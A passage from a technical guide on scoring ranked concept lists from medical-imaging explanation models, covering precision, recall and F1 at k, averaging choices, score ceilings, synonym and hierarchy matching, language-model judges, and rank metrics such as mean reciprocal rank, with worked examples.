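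XpertXAI passes the 11 probabilities to a decision tree. XpertCausal works in the other direction, from diseases to findings. It models the probability of a finding k, given the diseases the patient has, as

P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) × Π_j (1 − η_jk)

The product runs over the diseases present, η_jk is the strength of the link from disease j to finding k, and λ_k is the probability of finding k when no listed disease is present. If λ is 0.05 for an enlarged heart and the link from cardiac failure has strength 0.7, the probability of an enlarged heart is 0.05 with no listed disease and 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.715 with cardiac failure alone. Bayes' rule converts such probabilities into estimates of how likely each disease is given the findings. XpertCausal allows only the links in the radiologist's table, while a third model, Causal (Learned), uses the same formulas but learns all its links from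 the data.

As in the hilar-mass case, XpertXAI ranks concepts by predicted probability and XpertCausal ranks them by contribution. Causal (Learned) also ranks by contribution. Both causal models calculate contribution with log-likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a finding is with and without a disease. For each list, Rafferty and colleagues calculated recall@K, the share of the report's expert-labelled concepts that appeared in the top K, for K from 1 to 5. They then averaged recall@K over the X-rays for each K.

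XpertCausal captured the largest share at low K, where the gaps between models were widest. The gaps narrowed as K increased, and Causal (Learned) was slightly ahead at K = 5. Some narrowing is inevitable, since five concepts are nearly half the vocabulary. Rafferty and colleagues consider low K more important because a clinical explanation should be short.

XpertXAI and XpertCausal differ in both their ranking rule and their diagnostic model. XpertXAI's list comes directly from the concept predictor that the two models share, so its decision tree has no influence on the list. Ranking XpertCausal's concepts by probability would produce the same list. The result shows that ranking by XpertCausal's contributions matches the reports better than ranking by raw probability, but it doesn't show that the decision tree uses the concepts less sensibly. To test that, Rafferty and colleagues would have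 to rank the tree's concepts by contribution too. The two causal models share a ranking rule, so the gap between them is better evidence that the radiologist's table helped.

Ranking concepts by contribution agrees better with the labels than ranking them by probability, even though the labels record whether a concept is present. One possible reason is that AUROC compares different X-rays for the same concept, while a ranked list compares different concepts for the same X-ray. If the predictor gives "opacities" a high score on almost every image, its AUROC can still be good, but "opacities" will appear in most lists ranked by probability. Contributions may correct for this. They may also move findings typical of the predicted disease up the list, which would improve agreement without identifying what is in the image any more accurately.

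### How a radiologist rated XpertXAI

Rafferty and colleagues had earlier compared XpertXAI with other systems on 3,590 test X-rays, again using concepts from the reports. XpertXAI's two-concept lists had an F1 of 0.842, compared with 0.799 for XCBs and 0.658 for CXR-LLaVA, a model that writes whole reports. These values are higher than the harmonic means of the reported precision and recall (0.82, 0.70 and 0.53), so precision, recall and F1 cannot all have been averaged in the same way. The systems rank in the same order either way.

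A radiologist with more than ten years of experience also rated explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). XpertXAI received the top rating for all the healthy images and most of the cancerous ones. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on cancerous images but added false findings such as consolidation, and they did worse on healthy images. Heatmaps, which highlight influential pixels, mostly scored 0.

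These ratings measure agreement more directly than phrases in a report do, but they come from one person and 60 images. A consultant radiologist had also chosen XpertXAI's vocabulary, which may have made its explanations sound more natural to another specialist.

The radiologist's only criticism of XpertXAI was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules. Both are rounded growths in the lung, but nodules are smaller. Whether this confusion counts as a miss depends on how the evaluator matches terms and whether the vocabulary merges the two concepts. XpertXAI had 17 concepts, and XpertCausal reduced these to 11, partly by grouping closely related ones. Confusing two merged concepts no longer counts as an error, so scores from the two vocabularies are not comparable.

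### Exact names and synonyms

If the model's vocabulary and the experts' checklist are the same list, the evaluator only has to compare names. Otherwise, comparing names can miss terms that mean the same thing. Suppose experts marked plaque, scale and erythema, and the model's top three terms are plaque, redness and papule. Exact matching gives one hit. Adding a synonym table gives two, because erythema is the medical term for redness.

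Exact matching can miss most of the experts' terms. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) examined subject headings that experts had assigned to medical articles about statins. A program that searched the abstracts for the exact headings found about a sixth of those the experts had assigned, and about three quarters of the headings it returned were not on the experts' lists. A synonym table would not close the whole gap, because no method based on wording could recover certain kinds of missing headings.

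Synonyms also create duplicates. If the top three terms are erythema, redness and plaque, a script that lets several terms match the same finding counts three hits for two findings. *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test of language models on questions about HIV, avoids this with one-to-one matching, in which each predicted term can match only one reference term and vice versa. The list then has two hits, but "redness" still takes up a place and counts as a miss, although it is correct. Merging synonyms before ranking, and keeping the higher score, avoids both problems. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly delete any concept whose text embedding is too close to another's when they build a vocabulary.

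### Broader and narrower terms

Medical ontologies arrange terms from broad to narrow, so "raised lesion" might have papule, plaque and nodule beneath it. *MetaHQ* (2026), a tool for searching biological samples, counts a sample as positive if its label is narrower than the search term and neutral if its label is broader. In a search for cardiomyopathy, a sample labelled "autoimmune cardiomyopathy" is positive, but one labelled "heart disorder" is neutral because the disorder might be a different one.

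Applied to concept lists, the same rule accepts "raised lesion" if the experts marked plaque, because every plaque is raised. If the experts marked only "raised lesion" and the model lists plaque, the rule leaves the case undecided. The rule is logically sound, but it gives credit too easily. A model could list "raised lesion, colour change, surface change" for every image and get three hits on an image where the experts marked plaque, erythema and scale. A model that lists plaque, scale and papule for that image gets only two, although it names two of the findings exactly.

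*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a metric for radiology reports, gives a match between a broad and a narrow finding one third of the credit of an exact match. Each statement can also earn at most one unit in total, however many findings it covers. With the one-third rule, the vague list earns 1 and the specific list earns 2, which is a more sensible order.

*Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (2013) describes another approach, which adds each term's ancestors to both sets before comparing them. If the experts marked papule and the model lists nodule, both sets also contain "raised lesion" and "skin lesion". Two of the three terms in each set now match, so precision and recall are both 2/3 even though the model's term is wrong. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) applies this method to diagnosis codes, alongside a variant, CoPHE, that keeps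 count of the codes under each ancestor. If a model predicts three kinds of heart disease where the reference has one, the counts show the two extra predictions.

The credit can also depend on how rare the shared ancestor is. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026), which matches patients' signs to diseases, gives an ancestor the value −log((df + 1)/(D + 1)), where df is the number of diseases that have it and D is the total number. With 999 diseases, an ancestor found in 899 of them has a value of about 0.1, and one found in 9 has a value of 4.6. A shared ancestor as broad as "skin lesion" would therefore add almost no credit.

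### Language models as judges

A language model can recognise paraphrases that no table contains, but the evaluator has to give it rules, because phrases such as "effusion" and "no effusion" share most of their wording and mean opposite things. RadSEM, for example, forbids matches between statements that can't both be true. In a test with 599 findings, each reworded once with the same meaning and once with the opposite meaning, it rated the version with the same meaning as the better match 597 times.

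*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) handles contradictions differently. It pairs "moderate pulmonary edema" with "no pulmonary edema" because both concern the same condition, and records one error. RadSEM leaves both statements unmatched, so the same disagreement produces an omission and an unsupported finding. Radiologists who audited RadMatch on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. Both systems compare full findings in reports, so an evaluator who uses a similar judge for short concept names should have experts check a sample of its decisions.

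### MedConcept's three verdicts

In *MEDCONCEPT*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge concept lists for abdominal CT scans. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an image embedding with many units, only a few of which are active at once. They name each unit after the closest term in a medical vocabulary. The patient's list contains the most active units, ranked by activation without using a diagnosis.

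MedGemma, a medical language model, then compares each listed concept with the patient's radiology report and labels it "aligned" if the report supports it, "unaligned" if the report contradicts it or offers no support, or "uncertain" if the report is too ambiguous to decide. The score for each label is the share of listed concepts that receive it, so the aligned score is a form of precision@k.

| Dataset | Top 25 concepts | Change with the top 35 |
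|---|---|---|
| MerlinPlus | Median aligned score about 0.30–0.35, uncertain mostly below 0.1 | Aligned falls moderately, uncertain rises |
| AbdomenAtlas 3.0 | Median aligned score below 0.1, unaligned above 0.8 | Similar, with slightly more uncertain |

On MerlinPlus, the reports support roughly eight of the top 25 concepts in a typical scan. The drop in precision at 35 suggests that the order carries some information, because a random order would give the same precision on average at any cut-off.

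The low scores on AbdomenAtlas are harder to interpret. Haque and colleagues think that shorter or differently written reports are partly responsible, since a finding that is visible on the scan but missing from the report counts as unaligned. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, so the AbdomenAtlas lists may be worse. The scores barely changed when they varied the randomness of MedGemma's answers, which shows that the answers are repeatable but not that they are correct. Haque and colleagues have not yet validated them against clinicians' annotations.

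MedGemma judges each concept separately, so one sentence about fluid in the abdomen can support several overlapping entries. The verdicts also cover only what the model listed, so a list of 25 concepts could have a high aligned score and still omit a tumour that was the report's main finding. To detect that, an evaluator has to check which of the report's findings are in the list.

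## Computing precision, recall and F1 at k

Precision is the fraction of the model's top k concepts that the experts marked, and recall is the fraction of the expert-marked concepts that appear in the top k. Both need only three counts for each case: k, the number of concepts taken from the top of the ranked list; g, the number of concepts the experts marked; and h, the number of hits, which are marked concepts that appear in the top k.

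### The formulas

precision@k = h/k

recall@k = h/g

F1@k is the harmonic mean of the two. It stays close to the lower value, so a list can't earn a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. Substituting the two formulas gives

F1@k = 2 × (h/k) × (h/g) / (h/k + h/g)

The numerator is 2h²/(kg) and the denominator is h(k + g)/(kg). Dividing one by the other leaves

F1@k = 2h/(k + g)

*A Unified View of Multi-Label Performance Measures* (2016) uses the same formula under the name "instance-F1", dividing twice the overlap between two sets by the sum of their sizes. This form gives 0 when there are no hits, whereas the harmonic mean would require dividing 0 by 0.

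For the three invented images, the results at k = 5 are:

| Image | Marked (g) | Hits in the top 5 | Precision@5 | Recall@5 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 (plaque, scale) | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 (ulcer) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.333 |
| C | 2 | 1 (papule) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.286 |
| Mean | | | 0.267 | 0.722 | 0.373 |

In image B, the top five include the only marked concept, but F1 is 0.333 because the other four entries count as errors. Order within the top five doesn't affect the score, so F1 would be the same if ulcer were at rank 5 instead of rank 2.

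### Averaging over cases

The mean F1 of 0.373 is the average of the F1 scores for each image. Combining the mean precision and mean recall instead gives 2 × 0.267 × 0.722/(0.267 + 0.722) = 0.39. Pooling the counts from all images gives 4 hits, 15 listed concepts and 6 marked ones, so F1 is 2 × 4/(15 + 6) = 0.381.

The gaps are small here, but they can be much larger. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name "macro F1" both for the average of F1 scores and for the F1 of average precision and recall. The two can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. Opitz and Burst averaged over classes, but the same problem arises when averaging over cases. Suppose experts marked one concept on one image and 20 on another. At k = 5, the model's top five include the single concept on the first image and are all correct on the second. The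 F1 scores are 0.333 and 0.40, which average 0.367. Mean precision is 0.60 and mean recall is 0.625, and the F1 of these means is 0.61, well above the score of either image.

The F1 of averages is so high because it combines the second image's precision with the first image's recall. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds this version harder to interpret because it multiplies precision and recall values from different classes. The F1 of averages is never lower than the average of the F1 scores, so a published F1 that exceeds the F1 of averages, like XpertXAI's, can't be an average over the same cases as the precision and recall.

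Pooling gives more weight to images with many marked concepts. If k is the same for every image, pooled precision equals mean precision, but pooled recall (4/6 = 0.667) differs from mean recall (0.722). Averaging over cases is usually the better summary because a clinician reads one patient's explanation at a time. Evaluators should name the method they use. *MedicalBench* (2026), a test of concept extraction from medical notes, specifies pooled scores for finding concepts and case averages for finding the sentences that support them.

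### Ceilings

If the experts marked g concepts, a top-k list can contain at most min(k, g) hits, the smaller of k and g. Precision@k therefore cannot exceed min(k, g)/k, and recall@k cannot exceed min(k, g)/g. F1@k cannot exceed 2 × min(k, g)/(k + g), which equals 1 only when k = g.

At k = 5, perfect rankings for the three images would have precisions of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.40, with a mean precision of 0.40 and a mean F1 of 0.55. The model's mean precision of 0.267 is two-thirds of that maximum, so it is better than it looks on a scale that ends at 1.

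Real datasets have the same problem. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) examined programs that generate keyphrases for scientific articles. On a dataset with an average of 5.3 correct phrases per article, a perfect program would have an F1 of 0.858 at k = 5 and 0.626 at k = 10. The maximum score at a given k therefore differs between datasets with different numbers of marked concepts. For this reason, Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook chapter on search, warns that precision at k "does not average well".

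Recall can't reach 1 when k is smaller than g. *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search systems, gives the example of a query with 500 relevant documents, where recall@100 can't exceed 0.2. It uses capped recall instead, h/min(k, g), which is always 1 for a perfect ranking. But capped recall equals precision when k is smaller than g, so a paper that uses it should not call it recall. Dividing an image's precision by the highest precision possible for that image also gives capped recall. The simplest solution is to print the highest possible score beside the actual score.

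### R-precision and hit rate

R-precision avoids the ceiling by setting k to g separately for each case. Precision, recall and F1 then all equal h/g, and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the invented data, the top three concepts for image A include one of its three marked concepts, the top concept for image B is not ulcer, its only marked concept, and the top two for image C include neither of its marked concepts. The mean R-precision is (0.333 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.111.

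R-precision is far below the mean recall@5 of 0.722 because it gives no credit for near misses such as ulcer at rank 2. It also describes a list that no clinician would see, since the number of concepts an expert would mark isn't known when the list is displayed. Stanford NLP also questions why this particular cut-off should matter, although in practice R-precision correlates strongly with measures that use the whole ranking.

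Hit rate@k is the share of cases with at least one hit in the top k. In the invented data, it is 1/3 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 5. It is easy to understand but lenient. At k = 5, image C counts as a success even though the model ranked hyperpigmentation last.

A study of medical coding shows how much the choice among these measures can matter. In *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) matched 2,261 short notes from a Korean hospital to SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms. Three health information managers coded the notes without software suggestions, then again about four months later with software that returns 20 ranked candidates. A separate panel decided the correct concepts. The scores below are averages over notes.

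| Who coded | Hit rate@1 | Recall@1 | Precision@5 | Recall@5 | R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 0.837 | 0.582 | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.632 |
| Software alone | 0.701 | 0.505 | 0.243 | 0.734 | 0.620 |
| Managers with software | 0.868 | 0.606 | 0.216 | 0.686 | 0.674 |

About half the notes (51%) had more than one correct concept, so recall@1 could not exceed 0.698 even with perfect coding. For notes with one correct concept, precision@5 cannot exceed 0.20. The software placed that concept in its top five for 87.9% of these notes, yet its precision@5 on them was 0.176. Lee and colleagues therefore use the scores at fixed k only to compare the three conditions, and use R-precision to judge absolute performance.

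The software did worse than the unaided managers at k = 1 and better at k = 5 on both precision and recall, while the difference in R-precision was not statistically significant. Much of this is probably because the software always listed five concepts, whereas the managers recorded only those they thought correct, and precision@5 divides by five however many concepts are listed. The managers' concepts were also ranked in the order they recorded them, which may not reflect their confidence. Scores at a fixed k are easiest to compare when every method returns at least k concepts in a deliberate order.

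### Choosing k

If the interface shows a fixed number of concepts, k should equal that number so that the score covers the concepts the clinician reads. XpertXAI shows two, so its scores at k = 2 are the most relevant.

If no interface determines k, the typical value of g is a reasonable guide for choosing it. *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?* (2021) uses k = 8 and k = 15 because most of its hospital documents have no more than 20 codes, and k = 5 when it restricts the vocabulary to the 50 most frequent codes. For SkinCon, where the reviewed images had about 3.3 marks each, a k between 3 and 5 would be sensible. A much larger k guarantees low precision, and a much smaller one guarantees low recall on images with several marks.

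Which metric matters more also depends on what the list is for. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) argues that recall matters more in clinical coding, because searching a whole record for a missing code can take far more work than deleting a wrong one. In a two-concept explanation, precision may matter more, since one false finding takes up half the list.

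The evaluator should fix k before looking at any results. In the invented data, mean F1 is 0.356 at k = 2, 0.411 at k = 3, 0.435 at k = 4 and 0.373 at k = 5. Someone who tries all four and reports only the best would publish 0.435 without improving the model. Reporting results at two or three values of k chosen in advance is safer and makes papers easier to compare. *Multimodal Dual-Encoder Retrieval for Automated ICD Coding* (2026), which ranks diagnosis codes for hospital admissions, reports precision at 3, 5 and 8.

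### Cases with no labels and lists that are too short

An image of healthy skin may have no marked concepts, so g = 0. Recall is then 0/0, which is undefined, while precision and F1 are 0 whatever the model lists. If a fifth of the images have no marked concepts, including them lowers the highest possible mean precision to 80% of its value without them. The usual solution is to leave these images out of all three averages and report how many there were. Omitting them from recall alone would mean averaging recall over a different set of images from precision and F1.

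Leaving out cases with no expert concepts also hides a model's tendency to report disease in healthy patients, so the evaluator should examine these cases separately. If the method can return an empty list, the evaluator can score an empty list as 1 and any other list as 0. Lee and colleagues use this rule when measuring how far two managers agree on a note. The evaluator can also include a concept for normal findings, such as "unremarkable" in XpertCausal's vocabulary, so that g is at least 1.

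Sparse methods may return fewer than k concepts. Suppose k is 5 and a method returns only plaque and scale for image A. Dividing by the two concepts returned gives a precision of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 2/(2 + 3) = 0.80. Dividing by five gives a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.50. Yuan and colleagues and *ChatGPT vs State-of-the-Art Models* (2023) divide by the number returned. *Neural Keyphrase Generation via Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rewards* (2019) instead adds wrong answers until the list has five entries. One of the programs in that paper produced 3.8 phrases per article on average. Its F1 was 0.367 when its lists kept their original length and 0.291 at k = 5 with the added wrong answers.

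Dividing by the number of concepts returned describes what the user sees, but it rewards a method for listing only its safest concept. Evaluators who use it should also report the average list length and recall. Dividing by k is stricter because it treats unused places as errors. Filling the empty places with zero-score concepts is a poor compromise, because the method could then earn hits for concepts it never reported. If a method returns nothing for a labelled case, its recall for that case is 0. *MedicalBench* applies this rule to missing evidence. Dropping the case would reward the method for returning nothing on difficult images.

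### What one missing label can do

All these formulas treat an unmarked concept as wrong, although annotators can overlook concepts that are present. Suppose the model ranked crust second for image A, and another reader confirms that crust is present. The number of marked concepts then rises from 3 to 4, and the number of hits in the top five rises from 2 to 3.

| Image A | Original labels | With crust added |
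|---|---|---|
| Precision@5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Recall@5 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1@5 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 6/9 = 0.667 |
| R-precision | 1/3 = 0.333 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The model's list is the same in both columns. R-precision changes most because the extra label adds a hit and extends the cut-off to rank 4, where the model placed "scale".

Reviewing the apparent errors in a sample of lists can show how many are real. But if the reviewer checks only the unmarked concepts in one model's list, every correction raises that model's score. If crust is added to the annotations, for example, a competing model that ranked it ninth, outside the top k, would lose recall. The reviewer should check the top concepts from all the models together, without knowing which model listed which concept.

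### Scores for cases and scores for concepts

The test data form a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept. Precision@k, recall@k and F1@k measure, for each row, whether the right concepts rank at the top for that image. Most papers on concept models instead evaluate each column by measuring how well the model separates images that have the concept from those that don't.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed UniCon to use one set of concepts for both ordinary skin photographs and images taken through a dermatoscope. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, they report concept-prediction AUROCs of 0.910 on Derm7pt and 0.909 on SkinCon, with F1 scores of 0.778 and 0.820. These are good results for detecting concepts, but they don't measure how many of the first five concepts on a patient's list would be correct.

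A model can have a perfect AUROC for each concept and still rank the wrong concept first on an image. Suppose it gives plaque a score of 0.9 when present and 0.8 when absent, and gives ulcer 0.3 when present and 0.1 when absent. Each concept has an AUROC of 1. But on an image with an ulcer and no plaque, plaque (0.8) ranks above ulcer (0.3), so precision@1 is 0.

An average over concepts gives a rare sign the same weight as a common one, but an average over cases barely changes if the model never detects the rare sign. The choice of vocabulary can therefore strongly affect column scores. Wu and colleagues removed SkinCon concepts that lacked annotation values for more than 99% of images, which left 18 of the 48, so their results do not cover the rarest signs.

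The term "macro" is also used for different averages. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), "macro F1" means an average over labels, which here would be concepts, while Lee and colleagues use "macro-averages" for averages over notes. "Averaged over cases" and "averaged over concepts" are clearer. An evaluator should report both, since the concept scores can show which signs the model misses and the case scores describe the lists people read.

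### The concept existence metric

Aysel and colleagues test whether the concepts that contribute most to a prediction are visible in the image. Their concept existence metric ranks concepts by contribution (weight times activation), takes the top l, and calculates the share that the annotators marked as present. The formula is the same as precision@k, with l in place of k.

They applied it to a post-hoc concept bottleneck model trained on bird photographs with 112 possible concepts, and compared contribution with two other ways of ranking:

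| Ranked by | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| Activation | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Contribution | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |

The concept that contributed most was present in only about half the images, and in only 55.4% of those where the model identified the species correctly. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. The model detected concepts fairly well, as the activation row shows, but its final layer gave large weights to concepts that were often absent.

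For XpertCausal, ranking by contribution agreed with the labels better than ranking by probability. The opposite was true here, so neither rule always scores higher. The results may differ because the radiologist's table kept XpertCausal from learning implausible links. The bird results may also include concepts that counted against the predicted species, because Aysel and colleagues sort by the magnitude of the contribution. An absent concept with a large negative contribution would then count as an error. They describe their metrics as sanity checks and do not claim to measure how useful an explanation is.

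### Explanations without a wrong concept

Mean precision can hide how errors are spread across patients. It is 0.80 whether every list of ten concepts contains two errors or one list in five is entirely wrong and the rest are correct, but in the first case no patient gets a fully correct explanation. *ReCAP* instead measures the reliable concept acquisition rate, the share of cases whose explanation contains no incorrectly predicted concept. An explanation can report a concept as present or absent, so correctly stating that a lesion has no regular streaks counts as a correct prediction.

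Across five medical imaging datasets, ReCAP's explanations were free of errors in 84.7% of cases, compared with 65.4% for the strongest earlier method. The share of correct diagnoses that rested on at least one wrong concept fell from 27.1% to 9.6%.

Shorter explanations have an advantage on this measure. If each concept has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 81% of two-concept explanations are fully correct, but only 35% of ten-concept ones are. ReCAP's explanations averaged 2.0 concepts and the earlier method's averaged 4.7. To separate the effect of length, the researchers gave each method the same number of concepts on a dataset of blood cells. ReCAP stayed above 90% with 2 to 10 concepts, while the other methods generally became less reliable as the number grew. ReCAP's choice of concepts therefore also helped.

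An empty explanation would score 100%, so this rate should be reported with average explanation length and diagnostic accuracy. It is also unsuitable for a fixed-length list of concepts reported as present. With k = 5 and g = 3, at least two entries must count as wrong, so even a perfect ranking would score 0.

### Clarity

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine precision with two properties of the model: accuracy on the final classification, and sparsity, the share of the vocabulary that is inactive for an image. Clarity is the harmonic mean of all three:

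Clarity = 3SPA/(PA + SA + SP)

Here S is sparsity, P is precision and A is accuracy, each from 0 to 1. A low value for any one of them pulls the score down sharply. Two models that classify birds using 312 concepts show the effect:

| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts learned from expert labels | 0.775 | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
| Concepts scored by CLIP | 0.832 | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |

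The second model names the species more accurately, but about 85% of its active concepts are not in the annotations.

Panousis and Marcos also show why evaluators should not rely on binary accuracy, the share of all present-or-absent decisions that are correct. Two other models in the comparison had binary accuracies of 88.2% and 89.6% but precision of 0.175 and 0.474. Most of the 312 concepts are absent from any one bird, so a model that activates very few concepts can still be right about nearly all of them.

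In one study, 50 participants saw a model's active concepts for an image and judged whether its classification was correct. Average trust in each model correlated more strongly with Clarity (r = 0.975) than with precision alone (r = 0.940). The reported p-values imply a sample of about eight models, which is too few to show that the two correlations really differ.

Clarity does not include recall, so a model can score well while omitting an important finding. Sparsity, one of its components, also changes little with list length when the vocabulary is large. With 312 concepts, showing 30 instead of 10 lowers it only from 0.97 to 0.90. Clarity also includes diagnostic accuracy, so it can rise when the explanations have not improved. An evaluator who reports Clarity should report its three components alongside it.

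## Computing median rank, mean rank and mean reciprocal rank

Precision and recall at k count the expert-labelled concepts in the top k but don't measure where the others rank. In image C, the model ranked hyperpigmentation last of 12 concepts. Precision@5 and recall@5 would be the same if it had ranked sixth. Rank metrics use the positions, so they can distinguish a concept just outside the top k from one at the bottom of the list. Computing them requires the full ranking, not just the part a clinician sees.

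### Mean and median rank

Mean rank is the average position of the expert-labelled concepts, and median rank is the middle position. Lower values are better for both. The six labelled concepts in the invented images have ranks 1, 4 and 9 (image A), 2 (image B), and 3 and 12 (image C). Their sum is 31, so the mean rank is 31/6 ≈ 5.17. The middle two ranks are 3 and 4, so the median rank is 3.5.

These figures pool all the labels, which gives image A three times the weight of image B. Averaging within each image first gives 4.67, 2 and 7.5, and the mean of those is 4.72. An evaluator can also use only the highest-ranked labelled concept in each image. Those ranks are 1, 2 and 3, so the mean and median are both 2. This version measures how far down the list a reader has to go to find any concept the experts marked. A paper that reports a "mean rank" should state which version it used.

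When experts mark several concepts, even a perfect list has a mean rank above 1, because only one concept can be first. For the three images, perfect lists would have a mean rank of 1.67. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) describes a remedy used for programs that rank candidate facts, which is to remove the other correct answers from the list before ranking each correct answer. In image A, plaque then no longer pushes scale down the list, and the ranks become 1, 3 and 7. The mean of these filtered ranks over all six labels is 4.5, compared with 1 for perfect lists.

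### Mean reciprocal rank

The reciprocal rank of a case is 1 divided by the rank of its first expert-labelled concept. It is 1 for image A, 1/2 for image B and 1/3 for image C, so the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611

A higher mean reciprocal rank is better, and the maximum is 1. If a method returns no labelled concept for a case, the usual convention is to score that case as 0, as in *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (2023).

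MRR depends mostly on the top of the list. Moving the first labelled concept from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a case's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while moving it from 11 to 12 lowers it by less than 0.01. MRR is easy to misread as a typical rank, because a value of about 0.5 could come from a model that ranks the first labelled concept second in every case or from one that ranks it first in half the cases and 500th in the rest.

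MRR depends only on the highest-ranked labelled concept for each image. Image A would still have a reciprocal rank of 1 if scale and erythema had ranked 11th and 12th. MRR therefore suits tasks in which the user needs one correct answer, but it is a poor summary of an explanation that should contain several findings. It also distinguishes poorly between good models. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* points out that the reciprocal rank has only as many possible values as there are ranks, so ties between systems are common. Two models that nearly always rank some labelled concept first will have almost the same MRR, even if the rest of their lists differ greatly.

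Researchers also use the name "mean reciprocal rank" for other formulas. Hoyt and colleagues average the reciprocal ranks of all the correct answers, which for image A gives (1 + 1/4 + 1/9)/3 = 0.454. *Fast, Structured Clinical Documentation via Contextual Autocomplete* (2020), which ranks suggested terms for doctors' notes, subtracts the number of target terms from each rank before taking the reciprocal, and treats any result below 1 as 1. With three targets, plaque and scale each score 1 and erythema scores 1/6, which gives an average of 0.722. The same list can have an "MRR" of 1, 0.454 or 0.722, so a paper has to state its formula.

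### How the metrics respond to a change

The table shows the effect of two separate changes to the invented lists. One moves hyperpigmentation in image C from rank 12 to rank 6, and the other moves plaque in image A from rank 1 to rank 2.

| Metric | Original | Hyperpigmentation 12 → 6 | Plaque 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall@5 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Mean rank, all labels | 5.17 | 4.17 | 5.33 |
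| Median rank, all labels | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Geometric mean rank, all labels | 3.71 | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| MRR, first label | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.444 |
| Mean of 1/rank, all labels | 0.380 | 0.394 | 0.296 |

Hyperpigmentation moves up six places, which lowers the mean rank by 1 because the mean is taken over six labels. The median stays the same because the two middle labels, papule and scale, have not moved. MRR stays the same because papule is still the first labelled concept in image C. Moving plaque down one place barely affects the mean rank but lowers MRR by more than a quarter.

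With a long vocabulary, one badly ranked label can dominate the mean. If the vocabulary had 1,000 concepts and hyperpigmentation ranked last, the mean rank would be 170 and the median would still be 3.5. Reporting both is useful because a large gap between them shows that the model ranked a few labelled concepts very low. Hoyt and colleagues suggest a compromise, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ranks and responds to changes at both ends of the list.

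Evaluators who are mainly concerned about missed findings can report the rank of the last labelled concept in each image's list (here 9, 2 and 12). *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023) notes that metrics weighted towards the top of the list may include the lowest-ranked items but do not emphasize them.

### Vocabularies of different sizes

Rank 12 is last in the invented vocabulary but in the top quarter of SkinCon's 48 concepts, so raw ranks from vocabularies of different sizes are not comparable, even within one study. *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MMCBM, a concept bottleneck model for eye tumours that uses three types of imaging, and plots rank metrics for each type. The model's vocabulary has 47 concepts for fluorescein angiography, 30 for indocyanine green angiography and 26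 for ultrasound. A random order would have an average rank of 24 for fluorescein angiography and 13.5 for ultrasound, so a mean rank of 10 would be a good result for fluorescein angiography but only slightly better than random for ultrasound.

A simple normalised rank is

(r − 1)/(N − 1)

where r is the rank and N is the vocabulary size. It is 0 for the first place and 1 for the last. The mean rank of 5.17 in the invented data becomes 4.17/11 = 0.38. To allow for several labels per image, the evaluator can instead calculate the share of unmarked concepts that rank above each labelled one. For image A, the shares are 0/9, 2/9 and 6/9, and a perfect list scores 0 however many concepts the experts marked.

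Berrendorf and colleagues rescale the mean rank so that 1 is optimal and a random order scores 0 on average. When all vocabularies are the same size, their adjusted mean rank index equals 1 minus twice the mean normalised rank, which is 0.24 for the invented data.

MRR always lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on the number of candidates. Hoyt and colleagues found that the TuckER model had a higher MRR on a dataset with 14 candidate entities than on a much larger one. After they adjusted the scores for chance, TuckER did better on the larger dataset.

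Normalised ranks help in comparing models across vocabularies, but they can make a list look more useful to a reader than it is. In a vocabulary of 5,317 concepts, a normalised rank of 0.01 corresponds to about rank 54, which is further down the list than a clinician would read.

### Ties and concepts without a rank

The evaluator should also average rank metrics over all orders of a tie. This gives the same mean rank as using the realistic rank described earlier, but a different reciprocal rank. Suppose ulcer ties with two unmarked concepts for ranks 2 to 4. Its realistic rank is 3, which has a reciprocal of 0.333, but its average reciprocal rank is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 0.361.

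Sparse methods give most concepts a tied score of zero. Some evaluators leave these concepts out of the rank metrics, so a method can look better by missing difficult findings.

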